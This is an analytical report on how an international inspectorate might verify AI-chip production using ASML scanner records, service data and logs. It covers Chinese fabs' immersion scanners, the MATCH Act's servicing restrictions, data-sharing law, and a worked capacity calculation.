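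The customer's records could be false too. A foundry would find it difficult to leave out wafers, because its totals would no longer match the scanner logs. But it could record KESTREL as the switch chip and HERON as the AI processor. Every wafer count would still agree, and the foundry would have understated its AI wafers by two thirds. To detect this, inspectors would have to choose a wafer lot themselves and open one of the finished chips.

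## Immersion machines in Chinese fabs

An inspectorate would need service evidence most in China, where ASML knows least about its own machines. China has no known ASML EUV scanners, though American officials suspect that one is there, which ASML denies. Chinese fabs print their finest layers with immersion DUV scanners and multiple patterning. According to a published comparison that Tom's Hardware cites, a 7-nanometre process without EUV needs roughly 19 masks for multiple patterning up to the second layer of wiring, while one with EUV needs about 10. Each wafer made without EUV therefore needs more scanner time, so the supply of scanners is more likely to limit a fab's output. Tom's Hardware expects this to happen at CXMT, a large Chinese memory maker.

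Analysts disagree about how well these scanners can make AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC made with DUV on its new N+3 process. TechInsights expects the process to give low yields on data-centre AI chips, which are much larger. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that older immersion machines can still make advanced AI chips at scale, in a report summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). Huawei already gets its Ascend AI chips from such machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), so the disagreement is mainly about quantity and cost. When yields are low, each working chip takes more exposure passes, so an inspector who knew only the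 number of passes could badly overestimate the output.

### Where the counts come from

The press gives two figures for ASML's machines in China, about 1,400 and about 343. The larger one comes from Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, who said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 "lithography and metrology machines" there by the end of 2023. Metrology machines measure wafers but don't print on them. Elsewhere the same article calls the total "installed ASML machines", which readers could easily take to mean only scanners. Yicai Global's *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says* confirms that the total includes measurement machines.

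Chinese customs data give a rough check on Shen's total. According to the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, China imported 40 lithography machines from the Netherlands in 2019, then 57, 93, 78 and 176 in the next four years, or 444 in all. The other 950 or so machines in Shen's total must be metrology machines, lithography machines that arrived before 2019, or machines from other countries. His figure, now three years old, is therefore an upper limit on the number of ASML lithography machines in China at the end of 2023.

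The smaller figure, which covers only immersion machines, appears in an article by the Chinese chip-news account Xinzhixun, republished as Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). The article cites an unnamed report's estimate that Chinese fabs had acquired about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026. It also warns that this is a running total of imports, estimated from public data, and not a count of machines in working order. IO+ has repeated the number without this warning, writing in October that more than 300 such machines "are now thought to be running". In November, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) described them as 300 ASML systems that operate in China, without mentioning immersion.

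The total of 343 is plausible. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML sold 131 immersion machines worldwide in 2025. At that rate, 343 machines is a little over two and a half years of ASML's sales, and Chinese fabs have been buying them for much longer. But the number in use could be much lower. IO+ reports that CXMT and another memory maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and some of those may not be installed yet. The Huxiu article also doesn't make clear whether the estimate includes foreign-owned fabs in China.

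Machines from other makers would barely change the count. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7 percent. If its share in China is similar, other foreign makers add four or five machines to the 343. For now, then, ASML has sold nearly all the immersion scanners that an inspectorate would want to find in China.

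### Who may service them now

Dutch rules distinguish between models, and the breakdown in the Huxiu estimate fits those distinctions fairly well. The expectations in the table come from Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

| Model | Estimated number in China | Dutch export licence needed since | What Dassen expected in January 2024 |
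|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | 28 | September 2023 | No licences for China |
| NXT:1980i | About 270 | September 2024 | No licences for "a handful of fabs" |
| NXT:1970i and older | About 45 | September 2024 for the 1970i | The same for the 1970i |

The breakdown does not list the NXT:2000i, which Dassen named as the oldest model that would get no licences. Either none reached China or the estimate includes them in another group. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* explains that the 2024 change aligned Dutch rules with American restrictions from 2023.

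An export licence covers the delivery of a machine, while the rules for servicing it afterwards are separate and less clear. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported, from anonymous sources, that the Netherlands would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply parts for them when they expired at the end of the year. van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, adds that American toolmakers by then could no longer service their own most advanced machines there. Later accounts describe restrictions on ASML that fall short of a ban. The Huxiu article states that Dutch rules do not generally prohibit servicing in Chinese fabs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, ASML may do basic maintenance but may not carry out upgrades that improve a machine beyond narrow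 limits.

American rules also restrict what "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, may do for advanced Chinese fabs. TrendForce notes that the rules cover maintenance and certain American technology. A Dutch engineer may therefore be allowed to do a repair that an American colleague at the same company must refuse.

Within these limits, ASML has a large operation in mainland China. In 2023 Shen counted more than 1,600 employees there, up from about 500 in early 2018, as well as 12 warehouse and logistics centres and a repair centre. When ASML repairs a worn part inside China, the part doesn't cross a border, so the repair doesn't appear in customs data. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes ASML staff who work full-time at Chinese fabs, calibrating machines and swapping parts.

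ASML plans to hire about 300 more people in China in 2026, including service, support and installation engineers, according to an interview with Shen in *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (Liu, 2026). China's share of ASML's revenue had just fallen from 33 percent in 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Hiring engineers while the share of sales falls suggests that ASML expects the machines already in China to need more work, although Shen spoke of growing and changing demand.

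### Upgrades by independent engineers

In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese fabs had improved the performance of their ASML immersion scanners without ASML's help. Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) names the NXT:1980i, which can make 7-nanometre chips, as one of the older machines these fabs rely on. According to Tom's Hardware, the fabs bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

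The report rests on anonymous sources, and no one has published a list of the upgraded machines. It is still believable because the export rules created demand for these upgrades. ASML is allowed to keep an NXT:1980i running but not to improve it much, so a fab that wants better performance has to get the upgrade elsewhere.

These upgrades make ASML's configuration records less reliable. Suppose ASML's file lists a scanner as it left the factory in 2021, and outside engineers have since fitted a better wafer stage. The model and serial number would still match the fab's declaration, so an inspectorate comparing the two documents would find no discrepancy, even though both understate what the machine can do. ASML may also correctly list the scanner that supplied the stage as retired in another country, while the stage, its most valuable part, is in use in Shanghai.

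The effect on throughput is probably modest. If a fab had 40 scanners and upgrades made half of them 8 percent faster, its true capacity would be 4 percent above the figure in ASML's records. An inspectorate would struggle to measure utilisation that precisely.

Better overlay, the alignment of one layer with the next, could matter much more. Tom's Hardware expects small gains in overlay to add up over dozens of layers. In a hypothetical chip with 40 critical layers, if misalignment ruins 2 percent of the chips at each layer, about 45 percent survive. If a better stage halves the loss to 1 percent a layer, 67 percent survive, and the fab gets about 50 percent more working chips from the same number of exposure passes. None of this increase would show up in a count of exposures, even a perfect one.

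Second-hand parts also make the records of use less complete, because fabs do not order them from ASML. ASML cannot know such a part's history of wear unless its serial number turns up again.

A repair request might reveal how a machine has been used. TrendForce (2025) relayed a story from The National Interest, an American magazine, in which Chinese engineers damaged an ASML DUV machine while trying to reverse-engineer it and then had to ask ASML for technical support. The magazine cited unnamed sources, so this is weak evidence that it happened. The story still illustrates what a service relationship can reveal, because an owner with a broken machine has a strong reason to let ASML inspect it, even if ASML will find something the owner would rather hide.

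### The servicing ban in the MATCH Act

Members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. The original bill would have required American officials to press allied governments to require licences for servicing at certain Chinese fabs, "with a licensing policy of denial" (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). It would have covered fabs belonging to CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Two weeks later the sponsors had scaled the bill back but kept a restriction on ASML's immersion machines for the whole of China, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

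The later drafts are less absolute about servicing than the phrase "servicing ban" suggests. The committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would both require officials to presume that exports to the key fabs should be refused. The main clauses require a licence for servicing, without a presumption of refusal. But a clause about reports to Congress asks officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could be read as the same presumption. How strictly servicing was restricted would depend on how officials applied these clauses.

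The June draft defines servicing very broadly. It covers work "whether in-person or remote", and its examples include:

- installation, calibration, repair and refurbishment
- testing, diagnosis and troubleshooting
- software and firmware updates
- training, technical assistance and adjustments to the process
- passing on good practice in maintenance.

An ASML engineer in Veldhoven would need a licence to diagnose a fault from the log files of a scanner in a Chinese fab, and a trainer would need one to teach the fab's staff to do the same. The rules would cover Dutch machines because they apply to any item that contains any controlled American content. Existing fabs in China would be exempt if their owners are headquartered outside China and the other countries of concern.

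The June draft would give allied governments 240 days to adopt matching controls, up from 150 in the original bill, with one possible 60-day extension. The measure would expire after five years.

The MATCH Act had not become law by early December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. In July House leaders added it and two bills about AI chips to the annual defence bill, according to a press report on the website of the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate's agreement was less certain. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the final bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Days later Senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too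 broad and said it might have to wait until the next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

The Dutch government has campaigned hard against the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in November that the United States is not the boss of Veldhoven. According to an account on Huxiu, he planned to keep the measure out of the defence bill with help from the European Commission, Germany and France, and to ask Washington not to enforce it if that failed. The Netherlands accepts export controls in principle and has its own, but it objects to another country deciding by law what a Dutch company may repair, and it prefers to judge licences case by case.

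### Whether the machines would keep running

Supporters of the bill want the machines already in China to produce less. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that DUV machines need constant servicing and that ending it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. IO+ gives 12 to 18 months before yields suffer, and ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the tools would stop working within a year. These estimates differ partly because they describe different kinds of decline, but none is supported by a calculation or a case in which a fab lost its service. Supporters also want fairness for American toolmakers, whom Washington already restricts more tightly. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, says Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

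Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, predicts the opposite. In the remarks reported on Huxiu, he said that the machines would not stop if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over the repairs. Chinese fabs would have to learn to maintain the machines themselves, and they would keep that ability even if the policy later changed, so ASML would permanently lose its influence.

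Fouquet has an obvious interest in predicting that the ban will fail, because it would cost ASML a lot of money. According to IO+, Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cost 14 to 15 percent of revenue. The article on Huxiu attributes the same percentages to Bank of America, for a ban on both sales and servicing. The second description fits the numbers better, because 14 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue is about €4.6 billion, while the service revenue at risk in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

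The Financial Times report partly supports him. Engineers who can replace and calibrate a wafer stage can presumably do many ordinary repairs. But they did this work while ASML was still maintaining machines in China and supplying parts, so their success doesn't show that they could manage alone for years. Even the Huxiu article, which is critical of the bill, says Chinese fabs still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules and trace difficult faults. Without ASML, fabs would most likely keep many scanners running, strip some for parts and accept worse yields on the most demanding layers.

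### What ASML would no longer know

The debate over the bill has been about output, revenue and sovereignty. Its effect on what outsiders know about the machines must be inferred from how ASML gets its records, most of which depend on servicing the machines.

ASML would still have its list of scanner locations, but without service visits to confirm them, the list would start to go out of date. Its configuration records would go out of date faster, because independent engineers would do all the upgrades, not just those ASML is not allowed to do.

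Fabs would have up to 300 days between the law's passage and the new rules, and they would surely spend that time buying whatever they could. The June draft expressed concern about stockpiling of equipment during any extension. Parts orders would therefore surge in the last months before they stopped, when they would be least informative about how hard the scanners were working.

The draft lists diagnosis and troubleshooting but not simply receiving a machine's data, so ASML might argue that it could lawfully keep collecting log files over the remote connection as long as it did nothing with them for the customer. A Chinese fab sends the data in exchange for help, so it would have little reason to agree and would more likely disconnect. A lost connection from one fab can be a warning sign today, but if dozens of fabs disconnected in the same month for the same lawful reason, an inspectorate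 could learn almost nothing from it.

For the same reason, US officials could find it hard to learn whether the ban was working. ASML would receive no parts orders for a scanner that had broken down for good or for one that a Chinese service firm kept in excellent condition, so its records would look the same whether a third of the immersion machines in China had failed or none had. Officials would have to judge from the chips that reached the market or from intelligence. Chinese-made scanners would make this harder still, since ASML has no data on them.

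The scanners would still log their own work. Under an agreement that China had joined, inspectors could read the logs inside the fab, but they could no longer check them against service reports and parts orders from outside China. Some counters might also have restarted if independent engineers had replaced a control subsystem.

The bill could increase what governments know if officials granted many servicing licences. Each application would presumably have to identify the fab, the machine and the work, so Dutch and American authorities would regularly receive records about machines in Chinese fabs that ASML now keeps largely to itself. This would require a lenient policy, which the bill's sponsors do not want, and Chinese customers willing to be identified in the applications. IO+ reports that China has also adopted decrees this year that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if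 they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might therefore be punished in China for obeying a licence refusal.

Under the exemption for foreign-owned fabs, ASML would still have good records of the scanners that South Korean and Taiwanese companies run in China. But its records of the scanners at SMIC, which an inspectorate would most want to check, would get worse over time.

American toolmakers have already faced a milder service ban, which made them stop servicing their most advanced machines in China before 2024. Their etching and deposition machines wear out differently from scanners, but the loss of contact should be similar. A government that wanted to know how a ban would affect ASML's records could ask these companies how many of their machines in Chinese fabs they can still locate.

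## Who could release the records

Several organisations hold records about the same scanner, but that doesn't give them the right to share those records. ASML can lawfully keep a fab's log files for years and still break a contract or a law by showing one to an inspectorate.

### Four holders

| Holder | What it has | What limits release | Who could give permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab | Full logs, recipes, lot records | Contracts with its customers and ASML; national secrecy and data laws | Its customers, ASML for ASML's own secrets, sometimes its government |
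| ASML | Locations, service reports, parts orders, downloaded log files | Confidentiality agreements; the EU Data Act for machines in the Union | The fab |
| PDF Solutions, which runs secureWISE | Times and volumes of traffic | Contracts with fabs and equipment makers | The fab and ASML |
| The Dutch state | Licence files, customs data, anything it has demanded from ASML | Official secrecy; the purposes of export-control law | The Dutch parliament, by statute or treaty |

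The fab holds the most records, but it isn't free to release all of them. A foundry's contracts normally forbid it to reveal what a customer ordered. The logs may also contain ASML's secrets. ASML reports that its lithography systems produce real-time data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. A rival toolmaker would learn a good deal from those data about how the machine works, so ASML would not want to share them with inspectors from a country that is building its own EUV machine.

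PDF Solutions could release the least. It knows when a connection was working and how much data crossed it, but encryption hides the contents in transit. As an American company, it must also produce records if an American court orders it to. Many fabs originally agreed to deal with a different company. The system was called ILS when an ASML employee introduced it to customers in 2005 and 2006, and it has since passed through Telit to PDF Solutions, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, SEMI's short profile of that employee. Any permission to share records should therefore have to be renewed when the company that holds them changes hands.

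### Confidentiality between rivals

ASML does not publish its service contracts, so outsiders cannot check what it has promised chipmakers. In its 2025 annual report, ASML lists data about customers among the confidential information that a cyberattack could expose, and says it relies on employees, suppliers and partners to give access on a need-to-know basis. It admits that their mistakes or misconduct have already caused security incidents. Many commercial confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that a law requires. If ASML's contracts do too, a treaty that became Dutch law could compel ASML to disclose records, but a request from an inspectorate could not.

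The duty is delicate because ASML's largest customers compete with each other. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all make advanced processors for other firms. If Samsung learned how many exposure passes TSMC's newest process needs and how often TSMC's scanners stand idle, it could estimate TSMC's costs and see when TSMC was short of orders. ASML has to prevent this while its engineers learn from every site. Edison Alameda, the support engineer in Arizona, draws on weekly knowledge-sharing and on libraries to which colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe contribute, according to ASML's profile of him. Engineers who serve rival chipmakers therefore share what they know about faults. To protect each chipmaker's secrets, ASML has to leave a fab's output and recipe names out of a library entry on a failing wafer stage.

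Customers also have commercial power over ASML. Two customers accounted for 38 percent of ASML's 2025 sales, and the larger paid it €7.8 billion. Either could punish an unauthorised disclosure without going to court.

### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers connected products, meaning items that collect data about their use or surroundings and can communicate it. A scanner seems to fit the definition in the legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The fab would be the "user" of the machine and ASML a "data holder". Three of the act's rules matter most here:

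- The fab can demand any data that ASML can readily obtain from the machine, free of charge, with whatever is necessary to interpret it.
- The fab can tell ASML to send the same data to a third party.
- ASML may use the data only under a contract with the fab, and may not pass it to others for any purpose except to fulfil that contract.

The ban on passing data to others applies even for non-commercial purposes, so ASML could not share data with an inspectorate on its own initiative. But if the contract required ASML to send the inspectorate monthly reports, ASML would be fulfilling the contract by sending them.

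A fab can already read the logs stored on its own scanners. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets' *Data sharing guidelines* distinguish this direct access from access on request. A fab would need to ask ASML for files that ASML has kept after the machine overwrote them, or for the key to ASML's event codes.

These rights still apply to data that contains trade secrets, but with limits. ASML would have to identify the secret data and agree on safeguards with the recipient, and it could withhold the data if they could not agree. In exceptional cases it could refuse outright if it showed that disclosure was highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. The act lets it cite the uniqueness of the product and weak protection of trade secrets abroad, and both arguments suit an EUV machine well. Whenever it refused, ASML would have to notify the national authority.

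An inspectorate also might not qualify as a recipient. The act defines a recipient as someone acting for purposes related to a trade, business, craft or profession, which does not obviously describe a treaty body. A recipient must delete the data when it no longer needs them, and may pass them on only under a contract with the user. An inspectorate would want to keep records for years and show some of them to governments, so the fab would have to agree to both in advance. The right to share may not cover data from tests of new processes, which could exclude a fab's trial runs of its next generation of chips. How regulators would apply these rules to scanner logs is untested.

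The act gives public bodies only a narrow power to demand data. They must show an exceptional need, limited in time and scope, such as a public emergency or a specific legal task for which they have exhausted other means. Monthly monitoring would hardly meet this test. National public bodies and EU institutions have the power, but international organisations do not. A public body may, however, pass the data to a third party that carries out technical inspections for it. A government could not use the power to investigate an offence, so it would need another law if it suspected a fab of illegal production.

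In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the Data Act further. The changes, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), would confine these demands to public emergencies. They would also give companies another reason to refuse when trade secrets might leak to countries that protect them less well.

The act's biggest limit is that it covers only products on the EU market and users in the Union, so it applies to Intel's fab in Ireland but not to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. Most AI processors and much of their memory come from Taiwan and South Korea, where contracts and local law determine what ASML may disclose. The act does not prevent voluntary data sharing with public bodies or affect governments' powers over national security.

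### Export-control powers

Dutch officials would more likely turn to export-control law, specifically the EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821), which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. It requires exporters to keep detailed records of controlled exports for at least five years and show them to the authorities on request. Member states must enable their authorities to gather information on any order or transaction involving such goods, and may let them enter an exporter's premises. Dutch officials can therefore examine ASML's records of where it sent a controlled scanner and who the declared end user was.

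No one has tested whether these powers extend to a scanner's logs. Under the regulation, sending controlled software or technology out of the EU electronically is an export, so some of the updates ASML sends to Chinese fabs may create records that officials can demand. A log file sent from the fab to Veldhoven is not an export. Officials could argue that the log is still information about the original sale, because it shows whether the buyer kept to the declared end use. ASML could reply that a wafer count from 2026 has little to do with a sale in 2021. For new machines, the government could avoid this argument by requiring annual reports on location and use as a condition of the export licence, but many older machines never needed a licence.

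The authorities also face limits on sharing the records they obtain. The regulation provides for member states to exchange information with each other, with the Commission and, where appropriate, with countries outside the EU, but not with an AI inspectorate. Dutch officials have a general duty to keep confidential information secret, and the country's open-government act exempts business data that companies supplied in confidence. The Netherlands would probably need a new statute or a treaty before it could regularly send ASML's records to an inspectorate.

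### Chinese data law

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is stricter. Under Article 36, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan and revoke its business licence. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it covers a scanner's log.

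It is less clear whether an inspectorate would count as a foreign law-enforcement body. It would not be entirely foreign if China belonged to it, and its inspectors might have no power to punish anyone. Article 36 also refers to treaties that China has joined, so an agreement could include the required approval. Without such an agreement, a fab in Shanghai would be reckless to give the inspectors its records.

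Different rules apply when a Chinese fab sends ASML a log for a repair, because ASML is a company, not a law-enforcement body. The transfer needs a government security assessment if the log contains "important data", information that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. Under rules from March 2024, companies need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them it is or have publicly announced it. Data on the output of a fab that makes Huawei's AI chips is an obvious candidate for that designation.

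Article 36 covers data stored in China, so read literally it does not apply to a copy in Veldhoven. But another article makes people liable for handling data abroad in a way that harms China's national security, and ASML has staff and property in China. China could therefore punish ASML for obeying a Dutch order to hand over the file. ASML warns in its annual report that countries affected by export controls may introduce countermeasures, leaving it with conflicting rules and legal liabilities. It is unknown how either government would treat a scanner log in such a conflict.

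### The claim in a 2025 book

In November 2025, a new Dutch book about ASML claimed that the company had offered to give the United States information about its Chinese customers and to be Washington's "eyes and ears in China" (3DTested, *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, citing NL Times). ASML supposedly made the offer after selling China more DUV machines than an informal agreement with Washington allowed.

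In a statement on 20 November, ASML rejected any suggestion of an offer to act for a government and denied that it had "consciously and willingly" broken an agreement with one. ASML said that before the book was published, it had told its authors in writing that statements in it were highly inaccurate.

The denial is firm, but a company could give officials information without regarding itself as acting for them. The claim is also vague, because information about customers could equally mean scanner logs or the orders and expansion plans that any sales department knows.

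A Chinese fab could act on the claim without believing it. The fab would notice a remote shutdown, but it might never learn that ASML had passed on a production figure. It can check which files ASML downloaded, but not who read them afterwards. The fab controls the link, so its easiest protection is to send less data.

Replacing ASML's machines would be much harder. According to Euronext (2026), The Information reported that China plans to make only five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, far fewer than ASML sells in a year. A fab worried about what ASML might report is therefore likely to keep its ASML scanners and disconnect them, which would leave an inspectorate with the same production to check and less data. A published list of what ASML may report, and to whom, would reduce that worry, though it would not prove that ASML told nobody else.

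### Three routes to an inspectorate

| Route | Completeness | Independence | Risk to commercial secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab releases its own logs | High for declared machines of any make | Low | High for full logs, low for totals |
| ASML reports with the fab's consent | Medium, as it covers only ASML machines that send data | Medium | Medium, lower if ASML sends only totals |
| A state passes on what it obtained | Low and uneven | High from the fab, low from the state | High, because the fab cannot control what the state shares |

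The fab's own logs are the most complete source. They cover Nikon's scanners as well as ASML's, and the fab can add the lot records that link passes to wafers. But the fab is the party under suspicion and could leave out a scanner or edit a file. Inspectors could reduce this problem by copying the logs directly from the machines, though they would see a lot of information they don't need.

Reports from ASML would be harder for the fab to manipulate. Gerhardt describes scheduled downloads and automated performance monitoring, so regular reports might need little new equipment. A fab that could refuse consent each month would refuse whenever it had something to hide. An agreement could require consent for several years at a time and let inspectors visit promptly if a fab withdrew it. ASML has little reason to invent figures, but it would be reluctant to volunteer suspicions about a customer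 that provides nearly a quarter of its sales. The agreement should therefore specify what ASML has to report rather than let ASML decide.

A state can share information without the fab's consent, so it could reveal a machine that the fab had hidden, but it might share only what suits it. The Next Web reported that American officials kept their evidence to themselves in the 2026 dispute over a suspected EUV machine in China. If they had sent the same claim to an inspectorate, inspectors could not have known whether it came from a customs record or a rumour. State information can give inspectors a reason to visit a site, but it should not count as a measurement of what the site produces. Governments would also have to avoid using ASML's monthly data for other purposes, or fabs would stop sending it.

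Of the three, reports from ASML with long-term consent are the best source of regular figures. Inspectors can check the reports against the fab's own logs on site, and use tips from governments to look for machines that appear in neither.

### Totals without recipes or customer names

An inspectorate can do without most of what makes a log sensitive. ASML already publishes the record output of a single EUV machine without naming the customer. In 2021, when the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers for information about the chip shortage, TSMC replied but said it had left out customer-specific data. A daily report for each scanner could be similarly limited:

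- serial number and site
- total exposure passes
- hours in each machine state
- the first and last wafer numbers in the log
- the length of any lost connection, and the reason if known.

The report would leave out doses, sensor data, and the names of recipes, reticles and lots. It would still be sensitive, because it would show how busy the fab was.

Inspectors also need a way to check totals without taking the full logs away. They could use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file almost certainly changes the code. Each night the scanner would calculate the hash of that day's log, and the fab would send the hash to the inspectorate with the daily report but keep the log on site. Months later, inspectors could choose a few days, open the logs for those days at the fab, recalculate the hashes and count the passes.

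If a fab had reported false totals for three days in a 30-day month, inspectors who opened five days at random would have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If they opened ten, the chance would rise to 72 percent. A hash cannot reveal entries that were already false when the scanner calculated it, so inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the scanner's software.

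The inspectorate would need to be more careful with anything it published. Suppose a country has two companies with EUV machines, and the inspectorate publishes their combined total of 500,000 exposure passes for a month. The company that made 320,000 can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival made 180,000. Statistical offices face the same problem, and often withhold totals that cover fewer than three firms. Because so few companies own EUV machines, the inspectorate might be able to publish EUV totals only for large regions. It should also wait a few months before publishing, because a sudden rise in a foundry's output could reveal that a customer is about to launch a new chip.

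## Checking a declared capacity: a worked example

An inspectorate might receive daily totals from every scanner in a fab, or only a list of the machines. Either way, it would have to convert this information into a number of wafers before comparing it with the fab's declaration. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on a few numbers that outsiders know poorly.

### The formula

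For one kind of scanner, a fab's monthly capacity is:

W = M × r × H × u / p

- W is the number of wafers the fab can process in a month.
- M is the number of scanners of that kind.
- r is their specified throughput in wafers per hour.
- H is the number of hours in the month, or 720 for a month of 30 days.
- u is the effective-use factor, the share of the specified maximum that a machine achieves in practice.
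- p is the number of exposure passes each wafer needs on that kind of scanner.

The effective-use factor is availability multiplied by utilisation and by the fraction of the specified speed achieved on real wafers. With 90 percent availability, 90 percent utilisation and an average of 74 percent of the specified speed, the factor is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.6. Reticle changes slow the machine somewhat, but a high dose can slow it more. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. If 10 of those seconds are exposure time, a layer that needs twice the specified dose takes about 26 seconds per wafer, and throughput drops to about 140 wafers an hour.

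The formula gives the same result however the fab assigns machines to layers. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) shows this with four machines and a chip with four EUV layers. If each machine prints its own layer and handles N wafers a day, the line finishes N wafers a day. If all four print the same layer, then move to the next one together, they finish 4N wafers every four days, which is the same rate.

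The formula assumes steady production. A wafer can take up to six months to finish, so some of the passes in June belong to wafers started in January. If the fab doubled its wafer starts in spring, its exposure passes would rise only gradually. An inspectorate should therefore compare a month's passes with wafer starts from several earlier months.

### Six machines where four would do

A hypothetical fab declares 20,000 wafer starts a month, with 20 EUV passes per wafer, so it needs 400,000 EUV passes a month. At 230 wafers an hour and an effective-use factor of 0.6, one machine makes 230 × 720 × 0.6 = 99,360 passes in a 30-day month (720 hours). Four machines make about 397,000, which is roughly enough.

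Now suppose ASML's records show six EUV machines at the site. Six could process about 29,800 wafers a month, almost 50% more than the fab declared. The declared figure for wafer starts could still be true. The fab may have installed two machines ahead of a planned expansion, or it may use one for research and keep another in reserve for breakdowns. But the spare capacity would matter to an agreement meant to prevent a sudden breakout.

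The estimate also depends on how many passes the process requires. With 15 passes per wafer, six machines could handle 39,700 wafers, and with 25 passes they could handle 23,800. A fab that wanted to hide spare capacity could therefore overstate the number of passes. If it declared 30 per wafer, six machines would appear fully occupied with 20,000 wafers. Inspectors could test the claim by following one lot through the fab and counting its passes.

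### Replacing the assumptions with published figures

The assumption of 20 passes is well supported. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, put the average for advanced logic at 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025, rising to 25 to 30 in 2030 (*Business model and capital allocation strategy*, 2024). Individual processes differ more than this average suggests. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*, a secondary source, gives about 25 EUV layers for TSMC's first 3-nanometre process and about 19 for its cheaper successor. If both figures are right, an inspectorate relying on a declaration of only "3-nanometre" could be wrong by about 30 percent.

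High-NA machines make it less clear what counts as one exposure. In his figures, Dassen counts each High-NA exposure as two ordinary ones. A wafer with 18 ordinary exposures and five High-NA ones would therefore count as 28 exposures, although it passes through EUV scanners only 23 times. A declaration would have to state the actual number of passes through each kind of machine.

The throughput of 230 wafers an hour is realistic for a new machine with the latest upgrade. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports that ASML's current production model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour in one version and 230 in a newer one. This probably accounts for the two figures in ASML's annual report. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says that the first machines of this model processed 195 wafers an hour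 and the previous model processed 160. If two of the invented fab's six machines were the previous model, its capacity would fall by 10 percent.

The effective-use factor of 0.6 is much harder to support. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview that an EUV machine processes roughly 75 wafers an hour and is up about 90 percent of the time. That is 48,600 passes a month, less than half the number assumed for the invented fab. It implies a factor of 0.29 for a machine specified at 230 wafers an hour. Patel said he was ignoring improvements in throughput for simplicity, so his figure probably describes older machines better than new ones.

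Chen's estimate is lower still. In March 2026 the memory maker SK Hynix disclosed an order for EUV machines worth nearly 12 trillion won, or about $8 billion, which Chen takes to mean roughly 40 machines. He assumes that half of them will support 100,000 new memory wafers a month with five EUV layers each, so each machine would have to make only 25,000 passes a month. But because he works backward from the order and the planned output, he has to assume that SK Hynix bought about as many machines as it needed, which is what an inspectorate would want to find out. If ten machines were enough and the other ten were for a later expansion, the figure would double to 50,000.

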